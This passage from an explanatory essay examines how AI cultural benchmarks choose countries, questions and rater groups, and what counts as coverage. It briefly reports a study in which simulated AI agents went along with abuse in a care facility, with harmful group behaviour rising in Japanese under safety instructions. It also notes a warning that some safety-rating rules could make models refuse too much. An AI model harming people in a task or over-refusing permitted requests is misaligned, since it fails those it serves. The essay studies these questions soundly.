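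The hardest test was Africa, where colonial powers drew borders with little regard for language or culture. *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (Van Pinxteren, 2019) reports that 58 of the 64 African regions (90.6 percent) were still grouped with the other regions of their own country.

Van Pinxteren thought this result came partly from the choice of administrative regions. If a country has two ethnic groups spread evenly over two regions, both regions get the same average however different the groups are. He repeated the analysis with ethnolinguistic groups, using the Afrobarometer, a survey of 35 African countries. In the 26 sub-Saharan countries with data on more than one group, 126 of 187 groups, or 67.4 percent, clustered with others from their own country.

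Countries vary widely around that average. Botswana's nine groups formed a single cluster with no foreign members, while Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters and Zambia's four groups each fell in a different one. A benchmark team could treat Botswana as one unit without losing much information, but a single score for Uganda would hide large differences between its groups.

Even 67.4 percent may overstate how far people within a nation share values. The Afrobarometer's questions are mostly about politics, and the 32 that van Pinxteren used included the president's performance and the state of the economy. All Ugandans were judging the same president and the same economy, which would tend to make their answers more alike. But some groups had as few as 50 respondents, so random error could have put some of them in the wrong cluster, which would lower the figure. It is hard to tell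 which bias is larger.

Regions within a country can also pass this kind of test. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* analyzed the answers of 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia and found an individualism dimension much like the one that separates countries. Differences between regions were also linked to wealth, as differences between countries are.

In *On "Nationology"* (2021), Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend the use of nations to study culture on more theoretical grounds. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are not a relevant objection. Like Welzel and Inglehart in the dispute over the map, they rely on averaging to cancel random error and reveal a nation's central tendency, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". They compare the nation to a gravitational field that draws people towards this centre as they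 grow up, and they accept that other forces pull on people too.

Culture is surely collective, but that doesn't determine which collective to study. Averaging produces a central tendency for any group, even an arbitrary one such as people born on a Tuesday. Much of the variation it removes isn't random. An Indian average, for example, removes the differences between Tamil Christians and Punjabi Sikhs. The cluster analyses are much better evidence for the gravitational pull than the argument from definition is.

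Smith and Bond offer a more modest defence of national scores. They recommend treating a score as a rough sign of the setting people live in, including their laws, schools, families and language, because it has become hard to maintain that the score describes values a country's people share. Such a score can predict other facts about a country even if its citizens hold different values. Smith and Bond cite a meta-analysis that found 87 significant links between individualism and other national measures, with an average effect size of 0.46. They accept that the scores can't predict what individuals will do.

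### Why both sides can be right

A country can account for very little of the variance among people and still form a clear cluster. Suppose again that countries account for 10 percent of the variance among people, regions within countries for another 2 percent, and individuals within regions for the remaining 88 percent. Now survey 100 people in each region and compare the regional averages. Averaging 100 people divides the individual part by 100, so the variance of the regional averages is:

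0.10 + 0.02 + 0.88/100 = 0.129

Differences between countries contribute 0.10 to the variance of the regional averages, which is 78 percent of the total, up from 10 percent before averaging. The people are the same, but averaging has removed nearly all the differences between individuals. With 26 questions instead of one, the regions of a country would be easy to recognize as a group.

The result does depend on regions of the same country being similar. If regions accounted for 10 percent of the variance instead of 2, the country's share of the variance in regional averages would be only about 48 percent. So Minkov and Hofstede did learn from their data that regions of the same country usually differ less than countries do.

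Taras and colleagues' data also consisted of averages, but country accounted for only about 20 percent of the variance, probably because of who was in the samples. A regional sample in the World Values Survey mixes farmers, clerks and managers, so differences between occupations largely cancel out. Many of Taras and colleagues' samples contained a single type of person, such as students or middle managers, so those differences remained. The 558 studies also used different questionnaires in different decades, which would add to the variation within each country.

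Whether an AI team can use national averages depends on what it wants to claim. It can use them to check whether a model's portrayals of Sweden and Ghana differ in the right direction. But to find out whether the model gives Ghanaians good advice, the team needs to know how much the quality of that advice varies among them, which a single national score can't show.

### Culture as practice

Some researchers think that better groups would not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues draw on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to signal who they are, and treat culture as something people do. A Korean employee, for example, may speak formally to her manager in a meeting, joke with him over dinner, and use exaggerated formality to tease a friend. On this view, all of this is cultural behaviour, and a single score for power distance, or respect for hierarchy, captures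 almost none of it.

Smith and Bond defend national scores but concede part of this. They write that people think of themselves as members of various groups during a day, but seldom as members of a nation. The group someone has in mind at a given moment affects which norms they follow.

Some experimental evidence suggests that abstract values leave out a lot. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. For "protecting the environment", 62 percent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 percent of the Indians. The researchers had expected many such contrasts but found only two large ones, because people in the same country gave such varied examples. The comparison with India is also uncertain, since the Indian students answered in English and the researchers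 struggled to interpret some of their replies.

In a second study, 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom read 138 short examples of behaviour and chose which of six values each one promoted. The Brazilians matched 94 examples to the intended value and the British matched 110, and the two groups differed greatly on only five. One was "living your own life and not following the crowd", which 84 percent of the Brazilians linked to self-discipline and 83 percent of the British to freedom. A model could match both countries' ratings of how important freedom is and still link freedom to different behaviour than Brazilian students do.

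These results only partly support the practice view. They show that people attach different behaviour to the same value, but these differences were again larger within countries than between them, and most examples made sense in both places. The results also rely on behaviour that students described on a questionnaire, not on observed behaviour.

Zhou and colleagues make a related point about the text that models learn from. A web page that says Germans are punctual is a comment about how Germans behave, and a model that learns from such comments learns mainly stereotypes. Benchmarks whose questions come from web pages describing a culture have the same weakness, because a model could get full marks by repeating the stereotypes.

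Evaluators who took practice seriously would write different test items. The wedding team might currently ask whether couples in India need their parents' approval, and check the answer against a survey. Instead, it could have a woman in Chennai ask the assistant to help her tell her parents that she wants to marry a colleague of another religion. She might then ask for a message to her manager about leave and another to her closest friends. People who have been in a similar position would judge whether each message would work. The team could also vary the country and the situation separately to see which affects the quality of the advice more.

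Such a test would be slower and more expensive, and its scores would be harder to compare across countries. It would also be unnecessary for some questions. The legal age of marriage, for example, doesn't depend on who is talking to whom, so a national answer is what the user needs.

The team would also need to decide which situations to include. Lists of countries are easy to find, but nobody has a list of all the situations in which people might ask for help with a wedding. Zhou and colleagues admit that large gaps in theory and method remain. They suggest treating much of this work as localization, which means adapting a product for particular users and involving them in its design and evaluation. The wedding team could then start with the situations its customers in Chennai bring to the assistant.

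## How does the framework decide which cultures a benchmark includes?

Even when a team treats countries as cultures, its framework rarely determines which countries to test. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested image generators on ten countries. Johnson compared language models with survey answers from ten countries. Both studies relied on the World Values Survey to get a varied list, but only Iran and Japan appear on both lists.

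In practice, a framework rules out some countries but leaves a lot of choice among the rest. Much of that choice then depends on tie-breaking rules and practical limits, such as how many people in a country have joined a crowdworking site.

### Picking from the map's zones

Nayak and colleagues wanted countries from five continents and from different zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They chose these:

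| Zone | Countries |
|---|---|
| Confucian | China, Japan |
| African-Islamic | Iran, South Africa |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile |
| West and South Asia | India |
| English-speaking | Canada |
| Catholic Europe | Poland |
| Protestant Europe | Germany |

The benchmark leaves out the map's eighth zone, Orthodox Europe, so it doesn't cover Russia or Ukraine. Three zones have two countries each, so the team could have made room by dropping a country from one of them. The choice of South Africa and Iran for the African-Islamic zone is also odd. Most South Africans are Christian and most Iranians are Shia, so the benchmark has no country with a Sunni majority, although most of the world's Muslims are Sunni.

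The zones with two countries allow a rough check on whether one country can represent its zone. People from each country reported what was wrong with the generated images. Some complaints were about explicit elements, which the prompt had mentioned. Others were about implicit elements, which anyone who knows the culture would expect, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. About two-thirds of the comments from Brazil mentioned explicit elements, while those from Chile were more often about implicit ones. Comments from China and South Africa were split about evenly, and those from Japan and Iran were mostly about implicit elements.

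The two countries in each of the three zones differed. If the team had tested one country per zone, its result for the Confucian zone would have depended on whether it picked China or Japan. The comments partly reflect image quality, so these differences are only modest evidence about culture.

Besides the map, the source of the prompts also limited which countries could be included. The prompts came from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website, so a country without an entry there was left out. The team also needed at least 25 suitable people per country on Prolific, a site where people do paid online tasks. Participants had to have been born in the country, hold its nationality, have spent most of their childhood there and still live there. The team dropped the residence requirement for China because it couldn't find enough people otherwise.

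Johnson's ten countries were Australia, Colombia, France, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Russia, Vietnam and the United States. Johnson wanted variety in geography, religion, political system and income, along with known contrasts in survey answers. Choosing contrasting countries makes it easier to see which one a model resembles. It also means the ten probably differ more than ten randomly chosen countries would, so they are a poor guide to how much countries differ in general.

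A much larger sample avoids most of these choices. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took 77 countries and territories from the map for its CulShield benchmark. CulShield tests whether models know and respect about 2,020 taboos, roughly 26 per country. One taboo is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful.

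He and colleagues use the map mainly as a list of countries. This seems sensible, because the map is based on questions about God, abortion and trust, so it contains little information about customs involving hats. They also record when a taboo belongs to a smaller group, such as the Tu people in China, who don't eat horse, mule or donkey meat.

CulShield includes 77 countries but covers some much better than others. The team collected taboos from websites and kept one only if it came from an authoritative source, such as a government publication, or if at least two statements agreed on it. Countries that few people write about will probably have fewer taboos that pass. The questions exist in only three languages (English, Chinese and Spanish), so the benchmark can't test how a model handles Ethiopian taboos in Amharic.

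### Spreading countries along one scale

A team that uses Hofstede's dimensions can choose countries with a wide range of scores. Fukui (2026) did this for individualism in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. The study put ten AI agents in a simulated residential facility, under rising pressure to go along with abuse, and varied how many were instructed to behave safely. When more agents had these instructions, harmful group behaviour decreased in English but increased in Japanese.

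To see whether culture could explain the difference, Fukui repeated the experiment in 16 languages and gave each the individualism score of one country, the presumed main source of the model's text in that language. The scores were:

- **Above 50:** English 91, Dutch 80, Italian 76, French 71, Swedish 71, German 67, Polish 60, Spanish 51.
- **Below 50:** Japanese 46, Russian 39, Arabic 38, Turkish 37, Portuguese 27, Thai 20, Chinese 20, Korean 18.

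Spreading out the scores makes sense for this purpose because a correlation with individualism is easier to detect when individualism varies a lot. But the list has no language native to South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, and the selection rule gave no reason to add one. India scores 48 in Hofstede's older tables, between the scores for Japanese and Spanish, so including Hindi would have added hundreds of millions of speakers without widening the range.

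At least two of the scores are doubtful. Fukui assigns Portuguese to Brazil but gives it a score of 27, which is Portugal's score in Hofstede's older tables. Brazil's is 38. The 91 for English is the old American score, which The Culture Factor has since lowered substantially. The true range is therefore probably narrower than 18 to 91.

The choice of dimension also came before anyone knew which one mattered. In the first stage of the 16-language experiment, power distance correlated at 0.563 with one measure of how much the safety instructions changed behaviour, while the correlation for individualism was below 0.3. Fukui then used power distance in the formal hypothesis. With only 16 languages, this is weak evidence that power distance matters more, since the 95 percent confidence interval for 0.563 runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. Even so, languages chosen for their spread on individualism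 may well have a worse spread on the dimension the researcher ends up needing.

### Starting from languages

Some teams choose languages first and then find countries to match. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* had ten models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as average people from 20 countries. The researchers looked for countries whose language has many native speakers and is fairly exclusive to that country.

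This rule works well for Japanese, Thai or Turkish, but colonial languages don't fit it. Spanish isn't exclusive to any country, yet the study includes Spain. It also includes Portugal rather than Brazil, which has about 20 times as many people. As a result, the list has no Latin American country, and Tanzania is the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. Fukui assigned Portuguese to Brazil instead, so a result "for Portuguese" refers to different countries in the two studies.

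*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly solved this by matching some languages with several countries. English covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Nigeria, and Spanish covers Mexico, Spain and Argentina. The benchmark includes 13 languages and 19 countries and regions. The team wanted a balance of cultural regions and continents, but Brazil, Russia and Indonesia are missing. The only Arabic-speaking country included is the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreigners.

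In MAKIEval, models write short texts about everyday scenes, such as a person from a given country having dinner. Software then searches Wikidata, a public database, for the dishes the models mention. A dish without an entry can't count in the model's favour, which probably disadvantages cuisines that few people have documented online.

Zhao and colleagues also tried Hausa and Yoruba, two major Nigerian languages, but excluded them because the freely downloadable models wrote them very badly and often produced text unrelated to the prompt. The benchmark covers Nigeria only in English.

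Excluding the two languages is understandable, since counting dishes in unintelligible text makes little sense, but dropping languages because the models fail at them makes the remaining results look better. Suppose a model averages 60 points across 13 languages and would score 5 in each of the two missing ones. Its average across all 15 would be (13 × 60 + 2 × 5) / 15, or about 53. The team could have kept both languages in the results table and marked the output as unusable.

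### Ten countries, chosen four ways

An invented example makes it easier to compare the selection rules. Suppose a team can afford to test ten countries. It could choose them in any of these ways:

- **By map zone:** take the most populous country in each of the eight zones on the 2023 map.
- **By civilization:** take the most populous country in each of Huntington's eight civilizations. Nigeria counts as African here, although roughly half of its people are Muslim.
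- **By individualism:** mark ten evenly spaced points from 18 to 91, and take the country with the closest score on Fukui's list. If two countries are equally close, take the more populous one.
- **By population:** take the ten most populous countries in the world.

The zones and civilizations fill only eight places, so the last two go to the most populous countries not yet chosen, according to United Nations population estimates for 2024.

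| Rule | Who enters | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Map zone | Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, United States | Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Japan |
| Civilization | Bangladesh, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, United States | Ethiopia and the whole European Union |
| Individualism | Brazil, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, United States | China, Japan, and all of Africa and South Asia |
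| Population | Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, United States | Japan and the whole European Union |

Only Brazil, Russia and the United States are on all four lists. But the lists for map zones, civilizations and population share eight countries. These three lists are similar because they all use population, two of them to break ties. The map list adds France and Germany because the map has separate zones for Catholic and Protestant Europe. Huntington's list adds Japan because he treats it as a separate civilization.

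The same framework can give a very different list if the tie-breaks change. Nayak and colleagues also chose by map zone, and their list shares only Brazil, China, Germany and India with the one above. Readers who know only that a benchmark's countries were picked "by cultural zone" therefore know fairly little about which countries it tested.

The individualism list is the outlier. The gap between its ten points is (91 − 18) / 9, or about 8.1, so the points are 18, 26.1, 34.2, 42.3, 50.4, 58.6, 66.7, 74.8, 82.9 and 91. Six of them are above 50, and the only countries on Fukui's list that score above 50 are the United States and seven in Europe. As a result, half of the places go to members of the European Union.

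India and the African countries could not be selected because they aren't on Fukui's list. China and Japan are on it but weren't selected because other countries were closer to the marked points.

A single mistaken score can also change which countries are included. If Brazil's score is 38 instead of 27, the closest countries to the second point are China and Thailand, which both score 20. China has more people, so it replaces Brazil.

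Moving a country between groups can have a similar effect. If Nigeria counted as Islamic, another country would represent African civilization. Nigeria would still get in as one of the two extra countries, and Bangladesh would drop out.

None of the four lists includes an Arabic-speaking country, although more than 400 million people live in the Arab world. They are spread over about 20 countries, and each of these was passed over for a bigger country or one with a closer score. Spanish-speaking Latin America is missing for much the same reason. None of the lists would be useful to a company whose customers live mostly in the Gulf states.

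### Countries that no rule can pick

All of these rules depend on existing survey data. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey covered 80 countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, with more than 100 million people, took part in none of the first seven waves. It has no coordinates on the map, so a team that draws from the map can't select it.

Statistical weighting can't repair this. Survey researchers often correct for uneven sampling by giving each selected unit a weight:

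weight = 1 / chance of selection

A country with a one-in-four chance of selection gets a weight of 4, so it also represents similar countries that weren't selected. A country with no chance of selection would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, so the team can only assume that it resembles the countries they tested. This assumption is shaky because war, repression and poverty are common reasons researchers can't run a survey, and they may also change how people would have answered.

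The same kind of filter exists for other frameworks. A country needs a published score before anyone can choose it by individualism.

Survey coverage can still limit a benchmark that chooses countries by population. A team could include the Congo, but if it scores models against survey answers, it would have none from the Congo to use. It would have to write its own questions and find people there to answer them. This would cost more, but it is the only way to find out how a model does there.

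### Picking the questions

A framework can also determine which questions a benchmark asks. Johnson built the World Values Benchmark at Google in 2022 and 2023, and describes it in *Measuring the Machine* (2026). The seventh wave of the survey has more than 259 questions, and the thesis lists 22 for the benchmark. Johnson had three criteria:

- The question is one of those behind the Inglehart–Welzel map.
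- Its correlation with the map's axes is above 0.75.
- The United States answers it very differently from comparable countries, such as Australia and the Nordic countries.

The map directly uses eleven of the 22 questions. Four of the other eleven are about religion (its importance, belief in heaven, belief in hell, and attendance at services), and three are about neighbours people wouldn't want to have.

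A correlation of 0.75 means the question shares 0.75², or about 56 percent, of its variation between countries with the axis. So the second criterion mostly adds questions that repeat what the map already shows. This makes measurements of the two axes more reliable, because an odd answer to one question matters less.

The drawback is that the benchmark misses many differences unrelated to the axes. For example, two countries could be at the same point on the map even if 60 percent of people in one say that children should learn thrift and only 20 percent in the other do. If answers about thrift don't correlate with either axis across countries, the question fails the first two criteria, and the third is only about the United States. A model could then treat the two countries as identical without losing any points. Such differences are probably common, since Fog's review of cultural variables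 found three more factors after the first two.

Johnson also avoided questions that nearly everyone in the world answers the same way, such as how important family is. These questions are useless for telling countries apart, but they can be worth keeping because they can show that a model is wrong about every country. Google's LaMDA may have been such a model. When Johnson asked it "How important or not important is family in your life?", it put friends ahead of family in both of the replies printed in the thesis, which uses them to show how sensitive the model was to wording.

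The third criterion reflects Johnson's interest in whether models had absorbed American values. It makes the benchmark good at separating the United States from Australia or Sweden, but there is no similar rule for including questions that separate India from Pakistan, so the benchmark might not show that a model leans strongly towards one of those two.

Johnson doesn't claim that the two axes cover all human values, and starting with questions whose answers vary is reasonable. The benchmark is therefore a decent test of where a model falls on the map, but a much weaker test of whether it reflects a particular country's values.

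### Asking people what matters

Researchers can ask people what belongs in a test of their culture instead of taking topics from a theory. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people from 45 countries and regions to describe customs they knew from their own lives, such as reserving a seat in Singapore by leaving a packet of tissues on it. An AI assistant turned each description into a multiple-choice question, and the contributors then tried to make it hard enough that a model would get it wrong.

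People in different places chose different topics. Food came up in 39 percent of the Italian questions, and religion in 24 percent of the Israeli ones. Each person could write only three to seven questions, so no one person's interests could dominate a country's results. A team of researchers working through a list of cultural dimensions probably wouldn't have come up with the tissue packets.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used a global survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries as their standard. Respondents answered an open question about the most important "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture. Food made up 14 percent of the mentions in France and about 1 percent in India. Communication made up 14 percent in South Korea and less than 1 percent in India. A benchmark that gives every topic the same weight in every country would miss these differences.

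The answers also raise doubts about topics that researchers chose themselves. Zhao and colleagues picked MAKIEval's six topics (food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport) because they are concrete and easy to compare across languages. But in the survey, food and fashion together made up less than 9 percent of mentions on average, so half of MAKIEval's topics probably belong to areas that respondents seldom put first.

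However, the survey's wording may have influenced the answers. Artifacts come first in the question, and architecture and physical spaces was by far the largest heading, with 45 percent of mentions on average. If the question had started with values or customs, people might have talked about them more.

Asking people about topics also doesn't settle which countries to include. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues analyzed nine of the 13 countries in the survey. They left out Cameroon, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so the study has no African or Arab country.

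CulturalBench started with a list of places based on population and numbers of native speakers, then kept only those with at least ten active workers on Prolific. Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe are the only sub-Saharan countries it includes. It also includes Bangladesh, although fewer than 30 people there were active on the site.

The people who use such a site also tend to be young. Before filtering, about 92 percent of CulturalBench's South Asian contributors and 98 percent of its North African contributors were under 40, and about half of the North Africans were students. The benchmark is entirely in English. Older people and people who don't read English had little or no say in which customs it includes, though they may well know some customs better.

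Finally, CulturalBench uses a vote that works against minority customs. Five people from the country checked each question, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. Suppose a custom is familiar to 30 percent of a country's annotators and the rest say they don't know. The chance that at least four of five random checkers know it is:

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.03

A question about a custom that 80 percent of annotators know passes about 74 percent of the time, while one about a much less widely known custom might pass only 3 percent of the time. Chiu and colleagues started this stage with just over 3,000 questions and ended with 1,696. Many of the rejected questions were probably unclear or wrong, but some were about real customs of smaller groups. The team noticed that questions about Wales were failing because people in England couldn't answer them, so they sent those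 questions to people in Wales. They could do this only for the United Kingdom and the United States, because Prolific didn't let them recruit such specific groups in most other places.

Some groups within countries got into the benchmark anyway. One question is about how young Yoruba people traditionally greet their elders (men prostrate themselves and women kneel). At least four of the five Nigerian checkers must have agreed on the answer. The Yoruba are one of Nigeria's largest peoples, so many other Nigerians know the custom. The checkers would have been much less likely to agree on a question about one of the country's hundreds of smaller peoples.

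## What counts as covering the world's cultures?

Coverage is what a benchmark includes as a fraction of the whole it belongs to. Authors nearly always report the numerator, such as ten countries, 13 languages or 2,020 taboos, but often leave out the denominator. The denominator then tends to come from their framework. A team that works from the Inglehart–Welzel map thinks of the world as eight zones, while a team that starts from languages has several thousand to cover.

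The same benchmark can have 5 percent coverage or 88 percent, depending on what counts as coverage. Counting countries also overstates how much we can learn about the world from a benchmark, because the information from related countries partly overlaps.

### Ten countries, three denominators

CulturalFrames, the image benchmark by Nayak and colleagues, covers ten countries, including China and India, from seven of the map's eight zones. The table shows its coverage as a share of three different totals, using United Nations population estimates for 2024, and how those shares would change if the list of countries were slightly different.

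| Denominator | The ten countries | Without China and India | With Greece added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 UN member states | 5.2% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 8.16 billion people | 43.4% | 8.3% | 43.5% |
| Eight zones on the 2023 map | 88% | 75% | 100% |

China and India supply about four-fifths of the people covered, so population coverage gives very little information about the other eight countries. Adding Greece would fill the map's one empty zone, Orthodox Europe, and let the team claim complete coverage of the map, but it would add only 0.1% of the world's population.

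Population coverage also counts every Indian as covered, when the benchmark had 379 raters in all, or about 38 per country.

A benchmark's coverage also looks higher when it is measured against only the countries that surveys have reached. CulShield, the taboo benchmark by He and colleagues, includes 77 countries and territories. That is 31 percent of the 249 on the standard international list of country codes, but 66 percent of the 116 nations with survey data on the map's two axes in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023). CulShield covers three of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, or 0.04 percent, but more than a third of the world's people speak at least one of them.

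A company that wants to know how many potential users a test is relevant to probably needs the share of people the test covers. A researcher who wants to know whether a model works for people with different values needs the share of variation in values that the test covers, which is harder to calculate.

### Do people in different zones disagree about safety?

Leaving a group out of an evaluation matters most if its members would have answered differently. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) tested whether groups differ in how they rate harmful content. AI companies use such ratings to train models and to decide which outputs count as safe.

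Following citations from well-known safety datasets and searching major conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety" produced 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. Because a keyword search also turns up papers that contain no safety dataset, these figures don't show that fewer than 1 percent of safety datasets record this information, though eight is still a very small number to work with.

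Even in these eight, the number of countries covered depends on the proxy used for culture. The raters for DIVE, a dataset of generated images, lived in two countries, held 40 nationalities and were born in 50 countries. Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to the map's zones by country of birth or longest residence where they could, because recent immigrants may not have absorbed the values of their new country.

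They then used a multilevel model, which separates several influences on a rating:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + error

They added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to this model. Adding the rater's zone as well improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Same items across countries? | Does zone help beyond demographics? | Reduction in variance between raters |
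|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images | Yes, but unbalanced | No | None |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | No | Yes | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | No | Yes | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | Yes, balanced | Yes | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | Yes, but unbalanced | No | 2.1% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | Yes, balanced | Yes | 4.8% |
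| CREHate | Hate speech | Yes, balanced | Yes | 1.1% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | Yes, balanced | Yes | 3.2% |

The four balanced datasets are the best evidence, and zone helped in all of them. Zone also helped in CulturalFrames and PRISM, but those results are harder to interpret. CulturalFrames raters judged images of their own culture, and PRISM raters judged conversations they had started themselves, so the zone effects could come from the images or conversations as well as from the raters.

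The two failures don't show that culture is irrelevant. In NLPositionality, 97 percent of raters came from a single zone, which left little to compare between zones. In DIVE, zone helped before Saakyan and colleagues added demographics, so ethnicity and zone may have carried much of the same information.

The effect is real but modest: accounting for zone reduced the variance between raters by 4.6 percent on average, or 2.7 percent without CulturalFrames. Most differences in strictness remain among people with the same zone and demographics, much as most variation in values is within countries.

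### Items that only one group finds unsafe

A small average effect could still hide items on which groups disagree strongly. To look for them, Saakyan and colleagues needed several raters per group for each item, so they replaced the zones with the four quadrants of the map. A country's quadrant depends on whether each of its two scores is above or below zero:

- **Quadrant I:** secular and self-expression
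- **Quadrant II:** secular and survival
- **Quadrant III:** traditional and survival
- **Quadrant IV:** traditional and self-expression

A quadrant counts for an item only if at least three of its raters judged that item. Those raters also can't all be of the same gender or age group or, in some datasets, the same ethnicity. The researchers use the raters' votes to estimate H, the probability that a majority of people in that quadrant would call the item unsafe. They start by treating every possible share of "unsafe" opinions as equally likely, then update on the votes, so a few votes move H less than many would.

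Next, they calculate the probability S that one quadrant would call the item unsafe while every other quadrant with enough raters would call it safe:

S = H × (1 − H of the second quadrant) × (1 − H of the third) × …

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. Without raters from that quadrant, it would probably pass as safe.

In one example, none of the eight raters from Quadrant I found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but all five from Quadrant IV did. These votes give H = 0.002 for Quadrant I and 0.984 for Quadrant IV, so S = 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

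The rates were 13.9 percent in DIVE, 13.1 in DICES-990, 11.1 in CREHate and 10.9 in D3. They were 11.1 percent in NLPositionality (one of nine items) and 3.0 percent in Severity (two of 66 topics). Saakyan and colleagues excluded CulturalFrames and PRISM because quadrants could not be compared on the same items. When they raised the threshold for S from 0.5 to 0.7, the average rate across the six datasets fell from 10.5 to 3.4 percent.

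Some items will pass the lower threshold by chance. Suppose 30 percent of people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe, so there is no cultural difference at all. With three raters per quadrant, the item qualifies if the "unsafe" votes are 2 to 0, 3 to 0 or 3 to 1, in either direction. The chance of this is:

2 × (0.189 × 0.343 + 0.027 × 0.343 + 0.027 × 0.441) ≈ 0.17

With ten raters per quadrant, the risk of a chance result is still about 0.08. It is much smaller for items that almost everybody considers safe, but the published rates don't correct for it. One could estimate it by randomly shuffling the raters among the quadrants and counting again. Until someone does, 3.4 percent is safer to quote than 10 percent, though it too may include some chance results.

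Saakyan and colleagues conclude that about 10 percent of unsafe items could be missed, but their rates are shares of all comparable items, most of which may be safe. In DICES-990, the raters in India (Quadrant III) would probably call 223 of the 990 items unsafe, and 107 of those are culturally sensitive. A pool made up only of raters in the United States (Quadrant I) would therefore miss 11 percent of all items, but 48 percent of the items that the Indian raters would call unsafe, which is the relevant figure for an Indian user.

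Saakyan and colleagues warn that treating an item as unsafe whenever one quadrant objects could make models refuse too much or censor speech. Quadrant III alone accounts for 65 percent of the sensitive items in D3, DICES-990 and DIVE combined, so such a rule would mostly apply that quadrant's standards to everyone else. Saakyan and colleagues suggest adapting the model to the place where people use it.

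They also tested whether language models could stand in for the missing raters. On D3, the only one of the three tested datasets that has all four quadrants, none of four small models reliably beat a program that always answers "unsafe". The test leaves open whether today's strongest models would do better. A fine-tuned model was slightly more useful for picking out sensitive items for people to review, scoring 0.72 on a measure where always answering "sensitive" scores 0.67.

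### How much of this depends on the map?

Saakyan and colleagues looked at where the raters of all eight datasets fall on the map, and judged that Quadrants II and IV have too few. But the quadrants hold different numbers of countries and people, so it isn't obvious that each should have an equal share of raters.

The borders of the quadrants are also somewhat arbitrary. Rotating the axes or moving the zero point would put some countries in a different quadrant. The formula that converts component scores to map coordinates places a country with an average score on the horizontal axis at 0.38, so some countries with below-average self-expression still count as "self-expression" countries. Editions of the map from the 2000s put the United States in the traditional half, so using one of them would move the American raters from Quadrant I to Quadrant IV without changing their ratings.

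Quadrant II combines Confucian countries with Orthodox ones, and Saakyan and colleagues say this may hide strong disagreement within the quadrant. If raters in Japan consider an item unsafe and raters in Russia consider it safe, the quadrant's votes could split evenly, and the method might miss the kind of item it is meant to find.

In their appendix, Saakyan and colleagues compare the zones with two alternatives, the quadrants and the scores on the two axes, using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra variables. They write that zones fitted better than the axis scores in most of the datasets, but their table shows a clear advantage for zones in only three of the eight (CulturalFrames, PRISM and D3). The axis scores did better in DIVE, CREHate and Severity. With quadrants instead of zones, culture helps beyond demographics in five datasets rather than six,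 because PRISM drops out.

DICES-990 shows the limits of such comparisons. Its raters come from only two countries, so zones, quadrants and axis scores only separate Americans from Indians, and they fit equally well. Grouping countries by income or continent would fit just as well.

All the groupings in the appendix come from the same map. A fairer test would include groupings by language, income, continent or country, and perhaps eight random groups of countries as a baseline. The study gives good evidence that where raters come from affects their judgments of safety, but much weaker evidence that the map is the best way to group raters.

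Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They call the division into zones and quadrants reductionist, note that the map may stigmatize developing countries, and describe their rates as a rough estimate from unbalanced data. Because of the map, they also had to drop raters born in Sri Lanka, Sudan and Cuba, among other places, from the analyses of both DIVE and PRISM, so their study of missing perspectives left out some that the datasets included.

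### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in many societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor. Societies that share a custom for either reason are not separate pieces of evidence. Researchers still call this Galton's problem.

Countries' cultures are not always independent of one another. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of Italy and Spain, which studies often treat as independent although their vocabularies overlap by 80 percent and they share much of their history. Distant countries can also have related cultures. Claessens and colleagues mention Tonga and Tuvalu, which are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but inherited similar languages and customs from the same Polynesian population.

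Claessens and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between countries is associated with how closely their languages are related, which they used as a sign of shared ancestry. The share was roughly half for the map's traditional–secular axis and roughly 80 percent for its survival–self-expression axis. Yet of 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8 percent tried to correct for such links.

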